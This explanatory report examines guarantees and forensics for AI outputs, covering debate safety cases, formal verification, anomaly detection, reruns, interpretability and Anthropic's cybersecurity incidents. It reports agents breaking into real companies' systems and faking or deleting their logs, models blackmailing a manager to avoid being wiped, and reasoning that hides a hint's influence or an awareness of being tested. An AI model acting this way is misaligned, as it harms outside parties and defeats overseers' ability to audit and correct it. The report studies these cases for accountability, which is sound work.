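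Suppose a company uses an AI system to sort its emails into folders and retrains it every night. When customers start writing about a new product, the system may misfile a few hundred emails before it learns where they belong. The company doesn't need to foresee the new product, because the mistakes cost little and retraining corrects them. If each mistake costs $1 and the system misfiles 1,000 of a million emails, the total is $1,000, whichever emails they were.

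Now suppose that another system manages the company's backups, and one wrong command would erase them all. If it issues that command, retraining it that night may prevent a repeat but won't bring the files back. The loss is just as large even if the system's failure rate is one in a million.

Whether a decision is low-stakes also depends on whose losses are counted. One bad answer among 100 million is a small loss for the medical chatbot's developer, and retraining can improve the next million. But the answer was high-stakes for the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin, because retraining couldn't undo the bleeding. This is no objection to Christiano's definition, which was meant to isolate a research problem and wasn't about liability. Still, evidence that the chatbot was safe in the low-stakes sense would show very little about the answer she received.

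### What a regret bound allows

*Regret* is how much worse a learner does over many decisions than a benchmark, which is often the best fixed rule the learner could have followed from the start.

Consider a program that adjusts itself a little after each decision. If the adjustments are large, it overreacts to the latest example, and if they are small, it learns slowly. For a well-behaved class of problems, which mathematicians call convex, it is possible to prove that, in suitable units,

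regret ≤ 1/(2η) + ηT/2,

where T is the number of decisions and η is the size of the adjustments. The first term is the cost of learning slowly and the second is the cost of overreacting. Their sum is smallest when η = 1/√T, which makes the total √T.

Over a million decisions, the best η is 0.001, and the regret is at most 500 + 500 = 1,000. If each error adds one unit of loss, the program makes at most 1,000 more errors than the benchmark. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is 10,000. The limit on the average falls from one extra error in 1,000 decisions to one in 10,000, but extra errors could affect ten times as many people. The bound also doesn't show which decisions will be wrong. The errors could come mostly at the start, or all affect patients who take warfarin.

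Christiano's goal for low-stakes alignment is a model that, over T decisions, does worse than an aligned model of similar ability by no more than a fixed multiple of ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the number of decisions before retraining catches up. If the multiple and k are both 1, the bound for a million decisions is $1,000 when the worst decision costs $1, and $10 billion when it costs $10 million. Both bounds equal the cost of 1,000 worst-case decisions, so meeting them doesn't rule out a single one.

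Neural networks aren't convex, so even this bound is unproven for them. Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice and argues that the harder task is finding a good objective to train on. He also warns that low stakes aren't always safe, because thousands of small changes could together make the world worse if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

### A safety case built on debate

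In a *debate*, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a person judges who won, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that a skilled opponent will expose any lie, even one the judge couldn't have found alone. For example, one system might write a large program and the other claim that it has a bug. They narrow their disagreement until it depends on a simple fact, such as which version of a library the company uses, and the judge checks that.

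Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out how a company might use this method to argue that an AI agent is safe. Most of them worked at AISI, the British government's testing body. They imagine a slightly superhuman agent that does research for an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, on a question that would take people a week or two. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The safety case makes four main claims:

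1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Once the agent is at work, its failure rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with that failure rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim depends on the agent having tried its best strategies during training, because training can't reward a strategy that the agent never uses. An agent might avoid certain good arguments so that training won't reinforce them. Researchers can look for this by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which they call a major gap.

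The second claim is supported by comparing debate with an imaginary process in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. That process would take far too much work to run, but debate should give nearly the same answers, and those answers should nearly always be true. Random mistakes by the judges should cancel out over many debates, but biases the judges share would not.

To support the third claim, the company keeps holding debates and retraining the agent while it works. New kinds of task may raise the failure rate, as the new product did for the emails, until training lowers it again.

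The fourth claim turns a failure rate into a claim about harm. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as the agent can make it. They then argue that sabotage would take several bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to manage enough of them in one session. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions per session, and 0.1% of its actions are bad, independently of each other:

| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Chance that a session contains enough |
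|---|---|
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |
| 3 | 8% |
| 1 | 63% |

The failure rate is the same in every row, but the argument is convincing only in the first. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for an agent that wants to do harm, because it could save its errors for one session. If the 0.1% is an average over 1,000 sessions, one session in which every action is bad would be consistent with that rate. Resetting the data centre makes such coordination harder, and the company would accept a paper only if it passed several further debates.

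Imperfect judging also changes the regret bound to a multiple of ρk√T + ρε′T. If ρ, k and the multiple are all 1, and ε′ is 0.1%, each term allows 1,000 errors in a million decisions. In 100 million decisions, the first term allows 10,000 errors and the second allows 100,000. Retraining gradually deals with unfamiliar situations, but it can't remove errors that the debates fail to catch.

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third fails too, because an agent might behave well until it had one chance to do great harm, and retraining it afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to screen possible actions before the agent takes one, but say this would only partly solve the problem. They also conclude that the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques. Even if all four claims were true, someone harmed by a false research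 result couldn't use them to find out whether it was dishonest or an honest mistake.

### What has changed since the sketch

The sketch relied on a new form of debate meant to defeat *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose the question is whether an enormous number is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but finding its factors would take far too long. A dishonest debater insists that it is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who has to identify a false one will probably lose.

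*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. If exactly one of the 100 claims is false, the opponent can give each a 1% chance of being false. The dishonest debater gains only by identifying a badly wrong estimate, which it can't do without knowing where the factor is.

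In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued a new version of a preprint to correct an error in its main theorem. The error came from their definition of a stable argument, which is roughly one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. A conclusion supported by two thirds of a large number of studies is fairly stable, while a long chain of reasoning in which every step has to hold is much less so.

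The corrected theorem still gives an average guarantee. Under its conditions, a debater who has learned to play well answers a random question from a stated distribution correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, or 99.5% if ε is 0.1%. The debater must be able to answer every subquestion, and the argument must be stable. Each condition can fail in at most a share ε/s^(d+1) of cases, where s measures how unstable the arguments may be and d is the number of levels they have. With ε at 0.1%, s at 4 and d at 5, that is about one question in four million. When the conditions fail more often, an honest opponent can still beat false arguments on average, so the method becomes less useful rather than less safe.

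Pfau and Irving, who both worked on the sketch, helped found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory, in June 2026. Its founders want to prove, under assumptions about the training process, that methods such as debate make unsafe behaviour tolerably unlikely if training goes on for long enough. They don't aim to prove this for neural networks, and they point out that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe strategies. AISI's alignment team had expected such guarantees to be one part of a safety case, combined with behavioural tests and studies of a model's internal workings.

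*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises alignment safety cases as a whole because they mostly justify a system after its developer has built it. In older industries, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This practice would probably also help an injured person more, because an early record of a hazard can show what the developer knew and when.

### Proving a property for every input

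A proof can cover every input, including untested ones. Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to control a drug pump, and a few lines of ordinary code between them pass on either the dose the network requests or 5 milligrams, whichever is smaller. Without understanding the network, an engineer can prove that the pump never receives a request above 5 milligrams. This conditional guarantee applies to every patient, and it is possible because the engineer has examined the code itself, not just a sample of results.

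*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precise specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed extending it to powerful AI systems. A *safety specification* would define which effects are acceptable, and a *world model* would describe how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *verifier* would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least put a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't. They doubted that tests could ever justify enough confidence. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

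If the medical chatbot had such a guarantee, its specification might forbid recommending any drug that a particular reference work lists as dangerous to combine with another drug the user has mentioned. The developer could then truthfully tell each patient that the answer she received followed this rule.

The main objection is that a proof's guarantee depends on the quality of the specification and the world model. A dose of 5 milligrams might be safe for an adult but far too much for a child. The pump's code also limits each request but not the total, so a network that made ten requests in an hour could deliver 50 milligrams without breaking the rule. A specification that forbade any harmful dose would avoid both problems, but proving that the system met it would require an accurate model of how the drug affects every patient's body. For a chatbot, the world model would have to predict what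 people do after reading an answer.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled its plan to fund specialised AI because general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills anyway.

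Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new aims in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme has moved £18 million from AI training to tools for writing and checking proofs, and is starting with cybersecurity. Ammann thinks international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because verification has already worked there. Engineers proved properties of seL4, the core of an operating system, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs have historically become much harder as systems grow. Ammann hopes that AI can change this, but warns that it may be impossible to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. Proving that a chatbot gives safe medical advice would be harder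 still, because good advice is much harder to define than a stable grid.

### Outputs that carry a proof

Developers might not need to verify a whole model if each output came with its own proof. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and users would see only outputs that passed.

Suppose a model answers that 53 is the largest number that divides both 212 and 159, and gives three equations: 212 = 4 × 53, 159 = 3 × 53, and 53 = 212 − 159. The first two show that 53 divides both numbers. The third shows that any number that divides both must also divide 53, so it can't be larger than 53. Anyone can check this without knowing anything about the model's training or failure rate.

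In 2024 Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced *self-proving models*, which learn to prove each answer to a verifier. The proof can be a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions that a false answer is unlikely to pass. If a false answer passes each round with probability at most one half, its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

Unlike a failure rate, that figure sets the same limit for every input, including those the model handles worst, because the chance comes from the verifier's random questions. The model may still be unable to prove some of its answers. The user then gets no answer instead of a false one, which is a much better way for a medical chatbot to fail.

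The most obvious use is software, where Dalrymple wanted models to write code with a proof that it works in all cases, not only the tested ones. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends proofs of this general kind to computations that consult human judgement. Its method needs only one AI system instead of the two that debate requires. It could eventually cover questions that have no purely mathematical answer, but the proof would then show only that the answer follows from what people said when consulted.

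The main objection to using such proofs for advice is that they depend on their starting points. The chatbot might prove that its answer about ibuprofen follows from a drug database and the woman's messages, but not that the database was right or that she had mentioned everything relevant. If the software had cut her mention of warfarin from a long conversation, the chatbot could give a valid proof of a dangerous answer. The checker would need to confirm that the proof used the whole conversation.

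Ammann raises two practical problems that would matter in court. People who rely on a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use, and they may need to check it without seeing private information. Solving the second problem might have let Eric Loomis confirm that the company behind COMPAS had applied its secret method to him correctly, but not that the method was fair.

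### Whether an output arose in the normal way

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes a check that requires no definition of a correct answer. Suppose a model predicts what the security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. During training, the cameras show a diamond because there is one. In a new situation, the model might predict the same picture because it also predicts that a thief will take the diamond and tamper with the cameras.

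*Mechanistic anomaly detection* first explains why the model predicted a diamond during training, in terms of the model's internal computations. It then checks whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction, and raises an alarm if it doesn't, even if the picture looks normal. Filan (2023) discussed with ARC's Mark Xu how this might reveal bad behaviour without anyone knowing in advance what that behaviour looks like.

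A complete proof of why a large network behaves well is probably too much to expect, so ARC hopes to use *heuristic arguments*, which give reasonable estimates that can change when someone notices something new. For example, if two safeguards each fail on one in 1,000 inputs, the heuristic estimate would be that both fail together on one in a million, until someone found a reason why one failure makes the other more likely.

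If the method worked, a developer could show that the model produced a particular answer for the same reasons as its good answers in training. This would be especially useful against a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, because its reasons for behaving well would be different in real use.

So far, researchers have mostly tried simpler versions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, tested detectors on models trained to make systematic errors when a question contained a certain name. The detectors were designed to flag internal activity that differed from activity on trusted examples. They distinguished anomalous from normal activity very well on some tasks, but no detector did so reliably on all of them. In 2026, Resolution's founders said that research on heuristic arguments was still generating new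 conjectures in complexity theory, which suggests that the full method is some way off.

The biggest problem is that abnormality is an unreliable sign of a bad answer. A model that often recommends ibuprofen for a sore back might have recommended it to the woman for its usual reasons, and the detector would not have flagged it. A question about a newly approved drug might make the model combine facts in an unfamiliar way and set off an alarm, even though the answer is excellent. Anomalies are also rare, so a detector that checked every answer would probably raise mostly false alarms, like the pharmacist auditing 10 million recommendations. Investigators have an easier task after an incident, when they already know which output to examine.

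### What each method could establish about one answer

Suppose that each method worked as its supporters hope, and the developer had used it on the medical chatbot before the woman asked about ibuprofen:

| Method | What the developer could claim about her answer | How the answer could still have been dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Debate or a regret bound | Only that such answers are rarely wrong on average | It was one of the errors that the bound allows |
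| Formal verification | It was within the specification | The specification left out her combination of drugs |
| An output with a proof | It was correct, given the facts that the proof started from | The database was wrong, or her messages were incomplete |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | The model produced it in the normal way | The normal way gives bad advice to people like her |

The last three claims are about the answer she received, so they are more relevant to her complaint than any failure rate. But none of them would show that the developer was blameless. If the developer had left warfarin out of the specification to avoid delaying the release, the answer would be within specification, but she could reasonably complain about the specification itself.

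A correct answer can still be a bad one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that an AI system can win a debate honestly while choosing which true claims to make, and in what order, for some other purpose. A chatbot could tell the woman that ibuprofen relieves back pain and that most people tolerate it well, and mention the bleeding risk only at the end of a long reply. Every sentence would be true, but she might still take the ibuprofen.

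A failed guarantee also does not prove that somebody was to blame. A rare hardware fault could make the drug pump exceed its limit even if its engineers had proved the code correct and followed every good practice.

Formal methods could still make it easier to hold someone to account. Ammann notes that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. Ammann also wants the people a specification affects to have a say in the risks it allows. A court can expect an engineer to explain why the limit was 5 milligrams or why nobody listed warfarin, but not why training gave a neural network its particular billions of numerical settings.

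## Investigating one output after the event

Few AI systems come with a guarantee about each output, so an investigator usually has to start from a harmful output and work backwards. This can be easier with a chatbot than with a person such as a pharmacist, whose situation can't be recreated as closely. If somebody kept the right records, a developer can run the model many times under nearly the same conditions to see how often it gives the same advice.

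### What the records need to contain

The woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin can show an investigator what she typed and what she read, but the model's input also included the deployer's hidden instructions and any drug leaflet the software had looked up. It included only as much of the conversation as fitted within the model's input limit, so the software could have cut her mention of warfarin even though it appears in her screenshot. An investigator therefore needs the full input, the exact version of the model, and a log of every search or other tool the model used.

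The result of a test also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. At temperature T, the model raises its original odds to the power 1/T. Suppose the odds at one point in the answer are 99 to 1 in favour of "avoid" over "take". At a temperature of 1, the model writes "take" about once in 100 tries. At 0.7, the odds become 99^(1/0.7), or about 710 to 1. If the chatbot had been running at 1, an investigator who tested it at 0.7 would make the mistake look about seven times rarer than it was.

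Investigators usually can't expect to replay an output exactly, even with the same random numbers. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on what else a server is processing, may change one word, which then changes the rest of the answer. Keeping every log also puts privacy at risk, because the logs contain medical conversations. A deployer might reasonably delete most logs after a fixed period but keep those of anyone who complains.

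Agents that can use a computer may be able to alter their own records. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts and that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful fakery, all of it minor, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Logs are much stronger evidence if they are written by a separate system that the agent can't access.

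### Running the same input again

Suppose the records are complete, and the developer gives the model the woman's exact input another 1,000 times. This is called a *rerun*. A pharmacist reads the answers and counts those that recommend ibuprofen, however they are worded, because the original wording will hardly ever recur.

If 700 of the 1,000 answers are dangerous, the model usually fails on this input, and the true rate is very probably between 67% and 73%. Anyone else who asked the same question would probably have got dangerous advice too. A single test with her question would probably have exposed the problem, so the developer can't call her answer bad luck.

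If only one answer is dangerous, hers was a rare draw. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% range from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. (Her original answer doesn't belong in the count, because the investigation happened only because that answer was bad.)

As with Hilbert's die, the developer can still be responsible for a dangerous answer that comes up rarely and at random. Even an error rate of 1 in 40,000 would make her question more than four times as dangerous as the chatbot's average question about combining medicines, which goes wrong 5.5 times per million. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 and a million people send similar questions, about 1,000 of them will get the dangerous answer. But because the count is low, there may be no special trigger to find, so the investigator should ask whether the developer could have caught occasional errors, for example by running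 a separate check on every answer to someone who takes warfarin.

When the rate is high, changing one part of the input at a time can reveal the cause:

| Change to the woman's input | Dangerous answers in 1,000 reruns |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| Her question reworded | 690 |
| An up-to-date drug leaflet | 705 |
| Her earlier messages about warfarin restored | 3 |

Here the missing messages explain nearly all the failures, so whoever wrote the software that cut them has some explaining to do. The leaflet might still be out of date, but it made no difference to this answer. (Whether the answer then caused her bleeding is a separate matter, which no rerun of the chatbot can settle.)

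### When nobody can recreate the conditions

Investigators need the original model to do a rerun, and developers retire models. Henry quotes METR as saying that it could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had said its own researchers couldn't either. A newer model is a poor substitute because the developer may have trained it to avoid the disputed behavior.

The information available to the model can change as well. A website that an agent visited in July may look different in September, and some chatbots carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next. If the log leaves out those notes, the investigator is unknowingly testing a different input. So if 1,000 reruns produce no dangerous answers, the original answer may have been a very rare output, or the reruns may lack whatever caused it.

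Courts could treat a missing model much as they treat a missing log. A developer that retires a model while a complaint about it is pending, and keeps no copy, shouldn't benefit from the resulting doubt. Requiring every developer to keep every model running for the public would be excessive, but storing a copy for investigators costs much less.

### Whether written reasoning explains the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that one piece of written reasoning can't show what caused an answer, because the model might have reached the same answer by many other routes. They keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, have the model write the rest again 100 times, and compare the outcomes with and without that sentence's idea. A deleted idea often reappears a few lines later, so they repeat the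 deletion until it stays away and count how many deletions that takes.

They tried this on a scenario in which an AI agent at a fictional company reads that a manager is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 transcripts in which the model blackmailed him. Some of the reasoning included sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which looks like a clear motive.

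Sentences the models wrote about survival were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them made almost no difference to the chance of blackmail. The effect, measured by KL divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means two sets of probabilities are identical. For a choice between two outcomes, 0.003 is roughly the difference between a 50% and a 54% chance of blackmail. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues call the survival result a null finding only about what the models wrote, since something like self-preservation might still operate inside a model without appearing in its text.

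Reasoning can also leave out something that affected the answer. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when a hint changed a model's answer to a test question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. To study how such a hint works, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the note raised the chance of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they took reasoning that reached the professor's answer without mentioning him, and pasted longer and longer pieces of it into a version of the question without the note.

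The model chose the professor's answer more often as it received more of this reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so an investigator could not point to any single sentence as a lie. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", and think it is real but biased reasoning rather than a cover story.

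The same problem arises when a model screens job applicants. In one study, researchers gave a small model eight versions of a screening task that changed only the name on each CV, to suggest a black or white man or woman. Models almost never mention race or sex in their reasoning about CVs. But on average, differences in which sentences the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap between black women and white men. A rejected applicant might read that she was overqualified and never learn that the model gives this reason more often to people with names like hers.

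She could ask for the model to be rerun with a different name. Suppose it refuses her in 540 of 1,000 runs under her own name and in 480 of 1,000 under a name typical of white men. The name clearly affects her chances, but there are only 60 extra refusals out of 540, so the probability that it decided this refusal could be as low as 11%. That is still far better evidence than Warren McCleskey could get, because nobody could put his case to the same jury again with a black victim.

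Written reasoning may become less useful to investigators. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning now reveals less to a monitor.

### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Evidence like this would be useful to an investigator because it identifies a step behind one answer and tests it.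 But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much simpler than a long conversation about medicines.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The method trains two models together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so a description has to carry some information about them, but it does not directly reward descriptions for being true. The tool has helped auditors find cases where a model seemed to register that it was being tested but did not write this in its output.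 However, the descriptions can also contain made-up claims.

Investigators have good reason to be wary of a plausible explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested so many spots in the brain that some matched by chance. Several interpretability methods can similarly produce convincing explanations for untrained neural networks with random settings. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against a definite alternative. For one harmful output, that could mean using the same tool on similar outputs that were harmless. If the tool finds the same signal in those, the signal doesn't explain why the one output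 was harmful.

According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, Anthropic's interpretability team has found a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult to achieve, and has turned to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including forensic investigations of incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are currently a good way to decide what to test next, but a court shouldn't treat their output as a transcript of what the model was thinking.

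### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic used nearly all these methods to investigate the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The instructions didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic said that an outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment.

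Anthropic's September 2026 assessment examines three of the incidents in depth:

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | What reliably stopped the attack in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | A plain statement that the system was real |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised a real company's name | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real |
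| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise | A note from the operator forbidding access |

The three attacks look similar from outside but had different causes. Telling Opus 4.7 that its target was real would have made no difference, because its reasoning already described the target as real. When researchers added a business record that made the company look more real, the model kept interacting with it in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the figure fell to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining interaction was only reading.

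Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought this description was too generous, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

Belief is hard to define for a model, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means. They therefore checked whether different signs of a belief agreed. They showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described the system as real for about 1% of its actions.

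That comparison makes the original model look worse than it should, because the copies saw each piece without the earlier context, which included an instruction that there was no internet access. It was reasonable for the original model to give that instruction some weight, but not to let it outweigh everything else. Suppose the instruction justified odds of 100 to 1 that the internet was simulated, and each independent sign of reality was three times as likely if the internet was real. Five signs would multiply the odds that it was real by 3^5, or 243, making a real internet more likely than a simulated one. The signs weren't fully independent, since an elaborate simulation could produce many of them together, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was simulated.

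Other evidence makes the charge of bias more convincing. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, it answered that they might 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when they promised that no operator would read the answer. When they added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs.

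Anthropic concluded that the model showed *biased reasoning*, reading evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The second conclusion seems more reliable because it depends mostly on what the model did. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. The interpretability results were only weak evidence of hidden doubts. The tool that turns activations into text gave a "this is real" signal at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning.

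Reruns also showed that a good outcome was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When researchers restarted it from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed away in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further ten actions gave it another 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and 94% within 500. If instead 5.5% of runs would stop within the first ten actions and the rest never would, the chance would stay at 5.5% however long the model continued. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

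The investigation traced part of the problem to human decisions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach it to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle made success impossible. Employees found the version trained without these tasks much more usable, and the company released it despite its slightly worse results in alignment tests. Researchers later gave a half-trained copy more training of this kind, and its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. It still hasn't found a single root cause, but somebody asking who should answer for the attack can learn more from the decision to omit the tasks than from anything the model wrote.

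The people who set up the tests share the responsibility. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. When researchers gave the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of finding that its original target was gone.

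The assessment has some important weaknesses. Changing the wording of a question changed the models' answers. The reruns started partway through each attack, so the models may have continued partly because the transcript already showed them attacking. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in 40% when three more turns followed it. Inserting text is also an imprecise method. Macar and colleagues found that sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere usually had much less effect on a model's decisions than similar sentences the model had generated at the same point. Other AI models graded most of the results, and nobody could check them all.

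Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns or interpretability, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is a little surprising, since its mistake in July was relying on written reasoning. Comparisons of reruns with and without a single change seem more trustworthy than either the reasoning or the answers. Anthropic was also investigating itself, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study and agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

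### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that she suddenly entered the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It also says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

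A *reference-driver model* is a simulated human that investigators can put in the car's place. Waymo's statement doesn't explain its model, but the description fits NIEON, which its researchers published in 2022. The name is short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. To build it, they studied recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, marking when each situation began to depart from what a driver would expect and when the danger had become clear. People react quickly to a sudden surprise and more slowly to one that builds gradually, and the model uses this pattern to predict when an attentive driver would respond. It then simulates the braking or steering.

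This modelled driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is a demanding standard in some ways. Waymo's researchers reported that, in simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, the modelled driver would have avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software 75%.

The figures for Santa Monica are believable. For steady braking,

(speed at contact)² = (speed before braking)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance.

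If the car and the imagined human driver both braked hard, at about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, the difference between 6 mph and 14 mph comes from the human starting to brake about 0.3 seconds later. A computer could well react that much faster. But the estimate is sensitive to reaction time, because a human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than the model predicts would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, not 14.

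A more serious objection is that the model starts the human driver at 17 mph too. It can show that Waymo's software reacted faster than a person would have, but not that a careful person would have been driving that fast. By the formula, braking reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. If the girl had run out at the same distance ahead and the car had braked in the same way, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or 15.9 mph. On Waymo's own figures, driving 2 mph slower would probably have avoided the collision. The modeled human could have stopped in time from at least 9.6 mph, and probably from somewhat more, since a slower driver also covers less ground before reacting.

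The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with children nearby. The agency plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they keep to posted speed limits. It hasn't announced any findings.

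A separate federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes and recommends ways to prevent them. Its preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but gives no speed at contact, so the 6 mph figure still comes from Waymo. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, although a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. According to early accounts, including NHTSA's, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB reviewed the video and found that the vehicles were a queue of five waiting at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed in front of it.

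That detail makes the crash look more foreseeable, because parents often let children out of cars queued beside a school, and a driver who saw the queue might have expected children to get out.

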